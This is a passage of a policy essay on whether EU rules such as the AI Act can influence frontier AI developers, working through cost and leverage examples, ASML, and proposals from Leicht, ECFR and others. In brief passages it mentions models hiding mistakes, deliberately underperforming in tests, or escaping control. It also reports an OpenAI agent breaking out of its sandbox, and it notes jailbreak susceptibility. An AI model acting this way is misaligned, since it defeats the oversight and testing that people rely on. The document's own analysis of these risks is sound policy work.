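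During the wait, some customers switch to competitors with newer models, and the developer loses a fifth of what it would otherwise have kept in the affected markets. This costs it €25 billion × ¼ × ⅕ = €1.25 billion if it waits everywhere, or €5 billion × ¼ × ⅕ = €0.25 billion if it waits only in the EU. A separate EU model would cost another €0.5 billion a year to train and run, and under the heavier rule its release would also have to wait.

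| Option | Yearly cost under the lighter rule | Yearly cost under the heavier rule |
|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | €0.10 billion | €1.35 billion |
| Make a separate EU version | €0.60 billion | €0.85 billion |
| Release three months later in the EU | €0.35 billion | €0.35 billion |
| Leave the EU | €5.00 billion | €5.00 billion |

Under the lighter rule, the developer complies everywhere, because it has to do the work for Europe anyway and the tests and documents describe the same model that everybody else uses. Under the heavier rule, it delays the release only in the EU, which saves it €1 billion a year. Europeans then wait three months for a model that the rule did not change and that is already on sale in the rest of the world. Siegmann and Anderljung warned in 2022 that costly rules could similarly lead suppliers to launch in other markets first.

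A bigger European market would not solve this. If the EU provided 60% of the developer's earnings, delaying the release only there would cost €0.75 billion, still less than the €1.25 billion cost of delaying it everywhere. The market's size keeps the developer from leaving, but cannot make it delay elsewhere when releasing on different dates costs almost nothing.

Rules that change the model itself fall in between. Suppose the EU requires developers to remove certain material from the training data, which makes the model slightly less useful. If a developer then earns 1% less outside the EU, it loses €0.2 billion there. A second model would cost €0.5 billion, so the developer sells the filtered one everywhere. If it earns 5% less, it loses €1 billion and will build a separate version for Europe. The break-even point is 2.5%. Real figures would differ, but the more expensive training becomes,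 the larger the loss a developer will accept outside the EU before it builds a second model.

The developer could also ignore the law. The maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be €1.5 billion, so skipping €100 million of testing and documentation makes financial sense only if the chance of that fine is below about one in fifteen. The developer might take that risk if the regulator never checks, which is why Bradford includes regulatory capacity among her conditions.

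The same arithmetic gives the EU less influence over developers with few European customers. A company that makes a profit of only €50 million a year in the EU would rather leave than spend €100 million on compliance. A laboratory that publishes its models' parameters and makes its money elsewhere could easily be in this position. If it left, Europeans could still download its models, but the EU would have lost most of its leverage over the company.

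### Why companies may want a single standard

Bradford argues that even companies that would prefer laxer regulation would rather have one strict standard than several conflicting national ones. Conflicting rules mean more lawyers and more versions of the product, and a company may have to redo its work whenever another government acts. A developer that has organised its testing around the EU's code of practice therefore has reason to hope that other governments will ask for the same testing.

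A multinational that already follows EU rules everywhere may even lobby other governments to copy them, because it is at a disadvantage against local competitors that don't follow them. This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Siegmann and Anderljung note that some large technology companies called for an American equivalent of the GDPR after it passed, but they found only one EU regulation, a voluntary scheme for environmental management, for which anyone had demonstrated that company lobbying led other governments to copy it.

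This view also assumes that governments will accept a common standard. In *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Charles Mok, a researcher at Stanford University, argues that the effect looks weaker for AI than for e-commerce and social media, partly because many countries now want control over their data and models trained on their own languages. He still thinks the European market is as attractive as before, and more open to foreign companies than China's. National models would compete with those of the frontier developers but give the developers little reason to train different models for different regions. Strict rules on where data must stay would be a bigger problem, because they could force the developers to split their services.

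### Bradford's defence since the American turn

President Donald Trump began removing rules on AI soon after he returned to office in January 2025. Bradford responded that August with an essay in The New York Times, republished by The Salt Lake Tribune as *Trump wants to let A.I. run wild. This might stop him*. She argued that the United States can abolish its own rules, but American companies still have to obey European law if they want European customers. Apple and Microsoft broadly use the GDPR as their global privacy standard, and she thought the same "could at least partly hold" for AI.

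She thought OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice because they saw an advantage in doing so. Signing could win users' trust, avoid other regulatory trouble and let the companies streamline their policies around the world. Those benefits explain why a company might sign, but signing does not prove that the company changed how it builds models.

American deregulation both strengthens and weakens Bradford's argument. It makes the EU's rules stricter by comparison, so they are more likely to be the rules that force a company to change its behaviour. But it also makes selling Americans a version that ignores those rules more profitable, which raises R₂ in the inequality above. This could matter a lot for filters and release dates, but it hardly matters for testing and security, where the developer cannot easily separate the two versions.

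Bradford also denied that regulation is why Europe fell behind in AI. She blamed some of the weaknesses OMFIF lists, along with harsh bankruptcy laws, and noted that China has binding AI rules and still competes in AI. Her theory depends on this being at least roughly right, because if strict rules slowly impoverished Europe, they would also shrink the market that makes companies follow them.

She wrote that other governments were also moving in Europe's direction. South Korea had passed its own version of the AI Act, and Australia, Brazil, Canada and India were working on laws. That makes the United States look like the exception among large democracies. But Siegmann and Anderljung caution that countries facing the same problem may pass similar laws without copying anyone.

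Her case is weakest on whether Europe has the will to keep its rules. She wrote that the EU had made no concessions on technology regulation in its 2025 trade deal with the United States, and urged it to keep resisting. By then officials already feared new tariffs, and according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, the American commerce secretary later tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to further digital reforms. The Digital Omnibus nevertheless left enforcement against frontier developers on schedule.

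## The view that rule-makers without frontier developers lose influence

Even if the EU starts enforcing its frontier rules on time, several writers expect it to hold back from using them against a developer whose models its economy needs. They think access to Europe's market gives the EU little lasting power over AI companies abroad.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, makes the fullest case for this view in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (2026). The paper addresses people who work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Many of them lobby middle powers (states or blocs with economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier developer) in the hope of changing what laboratories in the United States and China do. Leicht calls that hope untenable. He accepts much of Bradford's mechanism, agreeing that if a developer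 has to change how it builds a model to enter a vital market, the entry rule is in practice a rule about development. But he doubts that Europe could keep enforcing such a rule once it became a real burden to developers.

Other critics have reasons of their own. These don't depend on one another, so it is possible to accept one and reject the rest.

### What Europe would lose by removing a model

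The AI Act's last resort is to take a model off the market. Developers will fear this only if they think the EU would do it, and removing a model would hurt Europeans more as models become more useful. *Europe 2031*, a scenario from June 2026, describes an extreme case in which Europe depends so heavily on foreign models that their providers gain overwhelming leverage over it.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the EU wants a safety change that would cost a developer €1 billion and prevent €10 billion in expected harm to Europe. If the developer refuses, the EU takes its model off the market until it agrees. Each year the model is unavailable, the developer loses €4 billion and Europe loses €20 billion.

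Each side can hold out until its losses exceed what it stands to gain. The developer reaches that point after a quarter of a year (1 ÷ 4), and Europe after half a year (10 ÷ 20). Europe loses five times as much per day from removal, but it has ten times as much at stake, so it can hold out twice as long. A developer that works this out will make the change without holding out.

A few years later, European firms have built the model into most of their work, and removing it would cost Europe €100 billion a year. Europe can now hold out for only about five weeks. The developer can still hold out for three months, so it refuses, and the EU has no credible threat.

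The result changes again if customers can switch to a rival's model and keep 90% of the benefit. Removal then costs Europe €10 billion a year.

| Invented situation | Europe's yearly loss | Europe can hold out for | Developer can hold out for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | €20 billion | 6 months | 3 months |
| Later, without a substitute | €100 billion | about 5 weeks | 3 months |
| Later, with a near-equal rival | €10 billion | 12 months | 3 months |

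Even a rival model that preserves just over 60% of the benefit keeps Europe's loss below €40 billion a year, which is low enough for Europe to outlast the developer. But the rival has to accept the safety change too, since the same law applies to it. If every leading developer refuses, Europe is back to five weeks. A united refusal would be hard to sustain, though, because the first company to comply could take over the others' European customers.

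The example also assumes that the developer earns the same €4 billion however much Europe depends on it. A company without serious competitors would probably raise its prices. If its European earnings also grew fivefold, to €20 billion, it could hold out for less than three weeks and Europe would win again. Europe is in the most trouble if it gets enormous value from a cheap model that nothing else can replace. That combination is odd because low prices usually come from competition.

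In June 2026, American restrictions cut Europe off from Anthropic's Fable 5 for a few weeks. The Recursive, a technology news site, reported disruption to businesses and governments across Europe. But AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* judged that the economic cost would probably be modest in the short run. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable and stayed on sale, open models were only months behind, and apart from some cyber defence, most work in Europe did not need the best model. The episode suggests that Europe had near-equal substitutes in mid-2026, though a single short interruption is limited evidence.

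Critics expect those substitutes to fall behind. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026), the gap between frontier systems and the next-best alternatives is already widening. Simon Grimm reports in the co-written post *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* that after Fable, an older Anthropic model was painful to use even for tasks where it had once seemed helpful. In trading or legal work, a slightly better model can bring a much larger reward. Leicht adds in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that in fields such as cyber defence, no fixed level of capability may be good enough, because what a defender needs depends on the attacker's AI.

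Leicht is less sure about other fields. In an interview with Reed (2026), he said that a lead of a few months in industrial research might matter little if a new product takes two years to come off the production line. Europe would therefore lose much more in some industries than in others by using the second-best model, and nobody has a good estimate of the total.

The developer's losses are uncertain too. The Centre for European Reform's *In tech, the death of the Brussels effect is greatly exaggerated* (2023) argued that a digital company cannot replace lost European sales by selling elsewhere, because it can already serve extra users outside Europe at almost no cost. Meta earned 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple earned 24%. Companies that threatened to leave usually backed down fairly quickly.

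Leicht (2026), in *Cut Off*, argues that frontier AI is different because every answer uses scarce chips, so a developer that loses its European customers can sell the freed capacity to others. He points to Anthropic, which was so short of chips that it sought data-centre capacity from its competitor xAI. If the developer in the example recovered half of its lost European earnings this way, it could hold out for six months, as long as Europe can today.

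The best reply to the whole argument is that the EU rarely has to take a model off the market, because it can fine the developer instead. Europe's dependence on the model matters only if the developer then threatens to leave, and leaving would often cost the developer more than paying the fine. The argument is much stronger when following a rule would cost the developer more than losing the European market.

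### Writing rules for technology that others build

Leicht calls the AI Act "a snapshot of 2023's best and worst assumptions about AI". The Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on the Act in December 2023, and models have changed enormously since. Faster lawmaking would help only a little, because the people who train frontier models are the first to learn what they can do and how they fail. A regulator that has never built a frontier model learns this later, often from the company it is supposed to check.

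In *Europe's regulatory double bind*, independent researcher Marco Perugini warns that Europe could end up writing rules for systems "built elsewhere, assessed elsewhere". The Commission wanted technical standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but by June 2026 it had not formally recognised any from the committee writing them. Perugini expects assessors to fall back on methods from the countries where the systems are built, mainly the United States. He concludes that Europe will regulate AI credibly only when it produces enough AI of its own to sustain independent assessment.

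The missing standards are good evidence that European rule-making is slow, but they matter most for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Frontier developers already have the code of practice. Leicht himself thinks the Act's weaknesses apply least to general-purpose models and calls the code's safety chapter very effective. The chapter goes out of date more slowly than the Act's compute threshold because it calls for state-of-the-art tests without specifying them.

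Flexible wording makes the regulator's knowledge more important, because staff at the AI Office have to recognise when a test is no longer state of the art. They may be able to do this even if Europe does not build frontier models. Most national medicines regulators assess drugs that no local company makes, although many rely on American or EU assessments. Perugini fears roughly this kind of dependence for AI.

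Britain's AI Security Institute is a closer comparison, but it can recruit from Google DeepMind nearby, and Brussels has no comparable pool of researchers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's unit for the most capable models as small, and the supply of independent evaluators as even smaller. Europe needs more people who understand frontier models, but it could hire and train many of them for a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer spends. The shortage is therefore a weak argument for building a European frontier developer.

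### Danger before the first sale

The AI Act may not cover a model that its developer uses only for its own research, and such use could be the riskiest kind. A company's newest model is usually more capable than the ones it sells. Staff may give it access to the company's code and computing systems, or use it to help design the next model. If it has learned to hide its mistakes, the next model could end up doing the same before outsiders have tested either one. A model that escapes its developer's control could also do damage in Europe even if it was never sold there.

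Leicht told Reed in June 2026 that coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, already made up much of the talent at frontier laboratories. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers what happens once AI has automated most AI research. If the best AI also improves AI fastest, the leader's advantage can only grow. The leader might then gain more by using its best model to build the next one than by selling it, in which case threatening to close the European market would have little effect.

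Leicht's *Cut Off* describes a less extreme future in which American security agencies get each new model first, followed by trusted American firms. By the time most foreigners have unrestricted access, the model's successor is already going through the same process. European rules about sale would then take effect after powerful people elsewhere had been using the model for months.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that harm can start during testing. The OpenAI agent involved had broken out of its sandbox, a closed test environment, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. But no leading developer has stopped selling models to keep them for its own research, so that part of the argument is a prediction.

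Developers have a strong reason to keep selling, because training is expensive and investors want revenue. Most models that matter inside a laboratory will probably end up in a product within months, perhaps in a more restricted form. The Act's duties then apply, and some of them are much easier to meet if the developer starts early. For example, securing a model's parameters at release does little good if someone has already stolen them.

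That reply gets weaker if laboratories sell a mild version of a model and keep a much stronger one for themselves. The AI Office could then receive excellent reports that cover only the weaker version. Governments that have laboratories in their territory are better placed to learn about the stronger one. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The EU would find it hard to demand the same of a company that sold nothing in Europe.

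### Rules that few politicians are watching

Leicht also thinks the political conditions for a Brussels effect no longer exist. He believes a law that uses a consumer market to change how companies abroad behave works best the first time. Mid-level officials negotiate it out of public view, and companies hire staff and set up procedures to comply. By the time powerful opponents notice, the law is hard to remove. He suggests this may explain the GDPR's success, but says opposition arrives sooner with each new law.

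Leicht argues that AI has now lost this protection. Governments see AI as vital to their security and economies, so they are reluctant to leave it to technical experts. Washington also watches closely which foreign governments regulate American technology companies. Whenever a European rule becomes annoying enough, a frontier developer can ask the American government for help. Leicht doubts that a Democratic president would welcome European regulation either.

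Leicht thinks the effort has also done damage in the United States, where safety advocates have to defend themselves against accusations that they are importing European ideas. Some organisations have said openly that they want to use foreign laws and treaties to constrain American companies. He argues that this has made it harder to agree even on treaties that would have constrained those companies only incidentally.

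The GDPR is an awkward example for his view. Members of the European Parliament tabled almost 4,000 amendments to it, and in 2013 Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance made data protection front-page news. The law still passed and spread abroad. However, its drafters did not face an American president threatening tariffs, so it shows only that a European rule can pass and spread despite heavy publicity.

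Some events since Leicht's January 2026 essay count against his argument. The frontier rules survived the Digital Omnibus, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information in August, shortly after President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs over an EU fine on Google under a different law. The Next Web quoted an OpenAI executive as saying that the company had worked closely with the Commission on the Act, and Google promised to meet all applicable rules.

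But Leicht's prediction is about burdensome enforcement, and answering a request for documents costs a developer little. The prediction will be properly tested only when the Commission orders a frontier developer to do something expensive.

Attention can also help a regulator. The AI executives' call for slower development gave von der Leyen a reason to talk about frontier risk in her September speech. If voters become frightened of AI, a government that drops safety rules to please Washington may lose their support. Leicht is probably right that the quiet period is over, but he gives too little weight to the possibility that public fear will create supporters for the rules as well as opponents.

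A de facto Brussels effect may also persist despite the politics. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) suggests that companies could come to treat the AI Act as their default benchmark for transparency and risk management. It will be years before anyone can assess the law's full impact.

### Models from companies with little to lose in Europe

Open-weight models cause a different problem, because their developers may earn hardly any revenue in Europe that the EU could take away. CEPS notes that DeepSeek's launch in January 2025 led to investigations in 13 jurisdictions. But to enforce a ban on the model, regulators would have to stop the spread of a file that anyone can copy to another website or share directly with other users.

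These models may also have weaker safeguards. CEPS cites the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found DeepSeek's R1 highly susceptible to jailbreaking, the use of cleverly worded requests to get round a model's safety training. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can also remove that training.

How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, Leicht estimated the lag at six to nine months for companies such as DeepSeek, close to CEPS's estimate of six months. Both figures are rough, and the lag may be longer for some skills than for others. If they are about right, a European rule that keeps a dangerous skill out of closed models gives people perhaps half a year before an open model has it. That time is still useful if hospitals and power companies use it to patch their systems.

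The most worrying forecast is that an open model will give far more people the means to launch serious cyberattacks. In the pessimistic scenario from CEPS, an open model matches the hacking ability of Claude Mythos within 18 months. In the *Europe 2031* scenario, such a model sets off a wave of ransomware in 2027, with malicious software locking victims' files until they pay. Europe already has good evidence that bans are hard to enforce, because its attempts to restrict DeepSeek have achieved little.

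CEPS proposes regulating the platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. This would help with ordinary businesses, which want a convenient and legal source, and could slow the spread of a dangerous model in its first days. But a determined criminal would get the file elsewhere, so the proposal offers little protection against the people Europe has most reason to fear.

Open release could also become less common. Leicht thinks that Chinese firms are moving away from it and that companies just behind the frontier will struggle to afford enough chips. Many also rely on distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which frontier developers have a strong incentive to stop. The investor Tunguz reports in the blog post *The Great Segmentation* that China's Z.ai released a smaller model under a permissive licence in August 2026 but made its flagship subject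 to a review tied to the hosting company's revenue. The review looks like a way to earn money from large cloud companies and doesn't show that open models are ending.

The open-weight argument is also in tension with the argument from dependence. If open models stay close to the frontier, the EU cannot control them, but Europeans can use them instead when the EU removes a closed model. If open models fall far behind, Europe depends more on a few American companies, but those companies then make nearly all the most dangerous models and have European revenue to lose. The two problems can both be at their worst only if open models are good enough for criminals but too weak for everybody else. That may be true of hacking for a while, since an attacker needs to find only one weakness.

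### What the critics would do instead

Leicht wants safety advocates in middle powers to stop trying to change how American and Chinese laboratories develop AI, and to help their own countries cope with the result. His first priority is resilience against misuse, because criminals will see rich countries with unprepared governments as good targets. He thinks the EU cannot regulate the models, so he hopes it will pay for defences. Europe's rearmament gives such projects a natural source of money and political support.

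Leicht also wants advocates to work on national AI strategies, even if this reduces governments' interest in safety regulation. If AI moves work and income from European employees to American laboratories, European governments cannot simply tax the laboratories to compensate workers who lose out, as Washington could. Countries that feel threatened may also start conflicts or use their control over chip supplies in desperation. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Leicht does not rule out that a stronger Europe could one day influence development again.

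Resilience is worth funding whatever one thinks of EU rules, because it helps against open models and laboratories that ignore Brussels. It is much less useful against an AI system that its own developer cannot control. Leicht answers that safety organisations have limited staff and credibility, and that they lose influence over defence and economic policy when they ask a country to use its bargaining power on behalf of the whole world. This is a fair point about lobbying, but a less convincing reason for the EU to neglect rules that already exist, since European defenders could use the reports developers file before release to learn what kinds of attack to prepare for.

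In *The smart second mover*, Luis Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, and his co-author, Saa-Requejo, argue that Europe should stop trying to catch up in building models and become very good at using them, much as the United States and Germany applied British technology in the nineteenth century. They would keep market access as leverage but move the EU's regulatory effort "from safety to value capture". They worry that European manufacturers will become like hotels that pay a booking platform up to 30% in fees.

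Garicano and Saa-Requejo's main tool is interoperability, which would let a customer replace one company's model with another's at little cost. Any foundation model sold in Europe would need a standard interface for connecting to other software. Companies that switched models could take their customisation data with them in a common format, and developers could not impose exclusive contracts. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point to the EU's Payment Services Directive, which created competition without requiring new banks by making existing ones open their systems to outside firms. They would also loosen the rules for AI in areas such as health care and manufacturing, pool industrial data and give tax relief to firms that adopt AI.

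The plan depends on several developers continuing to offer similar models, since the right to switch is of little use if one model is far better than the rest. The collapse in prices that Garicano and Saa-Requejo observed suggests they will, but Grimm writes on the same blog that the experience of Fable casts doubt on this.

The EU would also struggle to secure interoperability if the critics are right about dependence. Most safety tests cost a frontier developer little, but easy switching threatens its profits from customers who stay because leaving is too much trouble. A developer that could defy the EU over testing would have even more reason to defy it over interoperability.

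But if Europe got such a rule, it would gain leverage over safety too. In the invented example, a near-equal rival helps only if customers can move to it quickly, which a standard interface would let them do. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* similarly argues that portability and choice protect against subordination to the United States or China. Garicano and Saa-Requejo present value capture as a replacement for safety regulation, but most of the deregulation they propose concerns how companies use AI. The EU could adopt their interoperability rules and keep every duty it now places on frontier developers.

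## The view that Europe must first gain assets others need

Interoperability would make it easier for Europeans to leave an AI supplier. Other writers want Europe to own assets that the suppliers, or their governments, would struggle to do without. They think that until it does, EU rules will have little effect whenever a powerful company or country objects.

Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, blame Europe's weakness on the gap between "rule-making authority and material capacity". Their main example is the American order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot calls this danger a "kill switch", according to The National's *'Don't be a spectator'* (2026). He means that whoever controls the best models or key components could cut Europe off to coerce or punish it.

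In a dispute like that, Europe could use an asset to increase the other side's losses, for example by halting exports of chipmaking machines. An asset could also reduce Europe's own losses, as a good European model would.

### ASML and the chip supply chain

Europe's best candidate for such an asset is ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Chipmakers such as Taiwan's TSMC use these machines to make the processors that Nvidia and others design, and frontier developers train their models on those processors.

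*Why the EU needs an AI foreign policy*, from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), puts ASML's share of global lithography at 79%. It proposes that the EU identify such indispensable assets and trade them for things it lacks, such as computing power or access to the best models. An earlier ECFR paper, *Back to the future*, suggested using Europe's lead in lithography to secure an uninterrupted supply of AI chips.

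Export restrictions on ASML's lithography machines have already worked against China. ECFR notes that Huawei and its manufacturing partner have struggled to increase production of chips of seven nanometres or smaller, which is good evidence that lithography is a chokepoint. But the United States backed those restrictions, and Europe would now be using the same tool against American interests.

A halt to ASML's exports would also take a long time to hurt chipmakers. Suppose they produce 100 units of AI computing power this year, and new machines let them produce 40% more each year. They still have to install and test the machines ASML has recently delivered, so next year's output reaches 140 even if deliveries stop today. The year after, output stays at 140 instead of rising to 196, a loss of 29%. Meanwhile, ASML would lose sales from the first week. Refusing to service installed machines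 would work faster, but it would anger every customer at once.

The EU also could not use ASML to cut off one developer that refused a safety test. OpenAI buys nothing from ASML, and the factories that make its chips also make chips for phones, cars and European data centres.

The Netherlands would bear most of the cost. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that ASML earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe, so a general export ban would wipe out almost its entire business. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage but says using it would be "economically suicidal". ECFR acknowledges that the cost to the Netherlands could prevent member states from reaching the agreement its plan needs. Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* says that Europe has many companies that are critical to AI but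 cannot make full use of them without a more unified approach to export controls.

The United States also has leverage over ASML. IO+ reports that Congress is adding the MATCH Act to a defence bill. The act would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China, and the Netherlands and France strongly oppose it. Joris Teer of the EU Institute for Security Studies thinks building on strengths such as ASML is Europe's "only viable path" to more influence. But an EU-funded report on chips that he co-wrote in July 2026 lists dependence on American chip-design software and possible American limits on ASML's exports among Europe's main weaknesses.

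American pressure on ASML also has a downside for the United States. RAND's *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* supports the controls on sales to China but warns that they reduce the revenue that funds research that American AI hardware also relies on.

The EU has meanwhile chosen to cooperate with Washington on chips. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure chip supply chains, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). That November, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) described European opposition to American plans for an AI alliance. Still, the EU is unlikely to threaten the US over how OpenAI tests a model when it has just joined a US-led alliance.

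ASML is probably more useful for deterrence. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed limits on AI chip exports to 18 member states, and ECFR calls the EU's reaction muted. President Trump later rescinded the policy. If Washington cut off chips or models, Europe would already be losing heavily, so a threat to retaliate through ASML would be easier to believe. The threat could protect the EU's freedom to make rules, though it wouldn't make developers follow them.

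### Data and factories in return for signing the code

ECFR also suggests that the EU could promote safety directly by letting companies use European data or manufacturing capacity only if they sign the code of practice. A developer that wanted factory records to train an industrial robot, or a German plant to build it, would first have to accept the code's commitments on testing and security. ECFR hopes this would encourage other middle powers to adopt the European approach.

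The idea depends on AI companies needing more than text from the internet. ECFR argues that much of AI's value will come from specialised uses such as drug discovery, for which Europe has good industrial data, and that someone will have to make the drugs and vehicles AI helps to design. This seems plausible, but developers can often find similar data or factories elsewhere, whereas ASML's best machines have no rival.

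Some of the burden would fall on European firms. Private companies own most of the data and factories, and a carmaker would not welcome an order to turn away the AI supplier it prefers. The benefit also looks small because most leading American developers have already signed the code. The condition would mainly put pressure on Meta and on Chinese developers that want European partners. It would do more for safety if it required companies to carry out the code's commitments, since signing is little evidence that they do.

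### What the Transformative AI Strategy says on leverage

The most prominent recent plan is *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, an independent document from September 2026. Its contributors include former Commission vice-president Margrethe Vestager, Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, and Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the code's safety chapter. Leicht was one of its research leads, which need not conflict with his warning about chip leverage, because contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole strategy.

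Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one*, reports that the strategy calls for an alliance of willing member states to use the chokepoints Europe already controls, above all ASML, as leverage. The alliance would avoid some of the disagreement that worries ECFR because it wouldn't require all 27 governments to join, though any plan that relies on ASML would still need the Dutch government's support.

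The strategy's central aim is guaranteed access to frontier AI. It covers building European models as well as securing access to foreign ones, but concentrates on foreign access because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. This focus matters for safety because Europe can't easily use the same leverage twice. If it trades favourable treatment on lithography for early access to the next American model, it has less left to offer for changes in how the developer trains that model. A good deal might combine access with safety measures, for example by letting European evaluators test the model as a condition of selling it.

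The contributors also want more computing power in Europe. Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026) reports a goal of raising Europe's share of the world total from 5% to 15% by 2030, with €100 billion from Europe and €1.5 trillion from private investors. Schnitzer gives a total of about €1.3 trillion for 45 gigawatts of additional capacity, according to trend's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb*. Because the target is a share of the world total, Europe needs more capacity to meet it as other regions build. If the world's capacity triples by 2030, Europe will need nine times its current capacity to reach 15%.

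Data centres would give Europe some bargaining power if developers were short of chips and relied on European sites. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, Dada proposes attracting American companies to build them in Europe in return for firm agreements on access to their models. But the owners would still control the software and could move work elsewhere in a dispute.

One of the strategy's authors presented an overview of it on 18 November 2026 to the AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the meeting but mentions no decision on the proposals.

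### A public frontier laboratory

A European model would strengthen the EU differently, by giving it a near-equal substitute so that it could remove a foreign model from its market without losing much. A public laboratory could promise to keep providing such a substitute, which commercial rivals cannot do because they may raise prices, fall behind or obey an American export order.

Supporters often call this laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the physics centre near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to share the cost of large particle accelerators. *AI Preparedness*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a jointly governed institution with enough computing power to train frontier models. It would also do safety research and work with partners such as Britain, Canada and Japan. In its *Raise the bar submission*, CFG asks the EU to use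 RAISE, the EU's initiative for AI in science, to develop its own trustworthy general-purpose models.

The usual argument for public money is that nobody in Europe could build a frontier model alone. In *Three openings for Europe in the global AI ecosystem*, Pataki compares the $191 million it cost to train one of Google's Gemini models with a €13.5 million Dutch government project, and concludes that Europe has to "go big or go home". He prefers one large joint effort to a series of small national models, which he expects to fail.

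Those figures are old, and the cost would now be far higher. Schnitzer's estimate implies about €29 billion per gigawatt of data centre (1,300 ÷ 45). If the laboratory needed one gigawatt, its site would cost nearly three times the €10 billion in public funding that The National reports for up to seven AI "gigafactories" across the EU. Salaries and electricity would add to that. By comparison, IO+ reports that ASML has invested €1.7 billion in Mistral, making ASML the largest shareholder.

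The laboratory would also face rising training costs. CFG cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016. If that continued for four years, the largest training run would cost about 33 times as much as today (2.4⁴ ≈ 33), and a laboratory that opened then with a budget for today's frontier would be far behind.

Leicht says some safety advocates have hesitated to support European frontier models because doing so might add another party to the AI race, which he considers a bad reason. The worry seems weak if the European laboratory trails by a year, because OpenAI would have little reason to speed up in response. It is stronger if the laboratory succeeds, since European politicians would then want to stay ahead, or if it publishes advances that help everyone else go faster.

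CERN is also an awkward model for dangerous technology. Physicists there publish their results openly, but a frontier laboratory would have to protect its parameters from theft and might have to keep some findings secret, even from member states. A laboratory limited to safety research would avoid much of the racing problem and cost less, but it would not give Europe a substitute for foreign models.

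### Paying for expertise

Technical knowledge costs much less than chips. CFG wants governments to hire AI specialists at close to industry pay, arguing that without technical staff they cannot carry out any of its other recommendations well. It also wants Europe to invest in the basic science of AI safety and in research on making models resist jailbreaks.

CFG chose its proposals by scoring more than 40 policies for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and how well they would work in five futures, from a plateau in AI progress to AI systems that automate their own development. It kept 20 and rated six as very urgent, including expert hiring and safety science. The scores are the evaluators' judgements, so they don't prove the policies would work. But knowing more about AI would probably help European officials in any future.

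If each specialist cost €500,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, two hundred would cost €100 million a year, or 1% of the public money for the gigafactories. The obstacle is more political than financial, since many of them would earn more than the European commissioners they advise. Some would still leave for frontier developers, taking what they had learned with them.

Safety science could influence foreign laboratories without any threat. If European researchers found an inexpensive way to detect when a model deliberately underperforms in tests, developers in California might use it because it worked, but they could still ignore the EU's other requests. Expertise therefore gives Europe less bargaining power than ASML does, but it can make models safer more directly. It also helps Europe use any leverage it gains, because negotiators have to know which safety measures to request.

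### Joint coercion by middle powers

The most drastic proposal comes from Conjecture, an AI safety company, and ControlAI, a campaign group. According to Leicht, they call in their paper for middle powers to jointly restrain development of the most advanced AI, and to back this up by threatening to sabotage critical US digital infrastructure. He calls the paper "admirably honest" about what it would take to change American development from outside, and thinks it shows that the whole idea is unworkable.

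Leicht's main objection is that individual countries would gain a lot by defecting. Suppose ten countries join, and each thinks success would be worth €500 billion to it. Together they have a 40% chance of success, and each country that leaves lowers that chance by four percentage points. Leaving costs a country €20 billion in expected benefits (4% of €500 billion), but it saves the country €15 billion in American retaliation and earns it a trade deal worth €15 billion. Each country therefore does better by leaving, although all ten would be much better off if everyone stayed than if everyone left.

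The result depends on how seriously governments take the danger. In this example, a country that values success at more than €750 billion will stay. A government that believed advanced AI might kill its citizens would value success far more than that, so Leicht's prediction assumes that most governments don't believe this or won't act on it. He is probably right about the present, though a disaster could change their minds.

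Countries also have more reason to stay in a coalition if its plan cannot work without them. Dada favours a coalition of middle powers that combines ASML with South Korean memory chips, Japanese chipmaking equipment and other assets, because technological progress could make any one of them redundant. If the plan would collapse without South Korea, South Korea knows it would lose the whole benefit by leaving. A few essential suppliers might therefore hold together better than a large alliance. Dada wants the coalition to negotiate access to frontier AI, and each member's voters would also find that much easier to support than sabotage.

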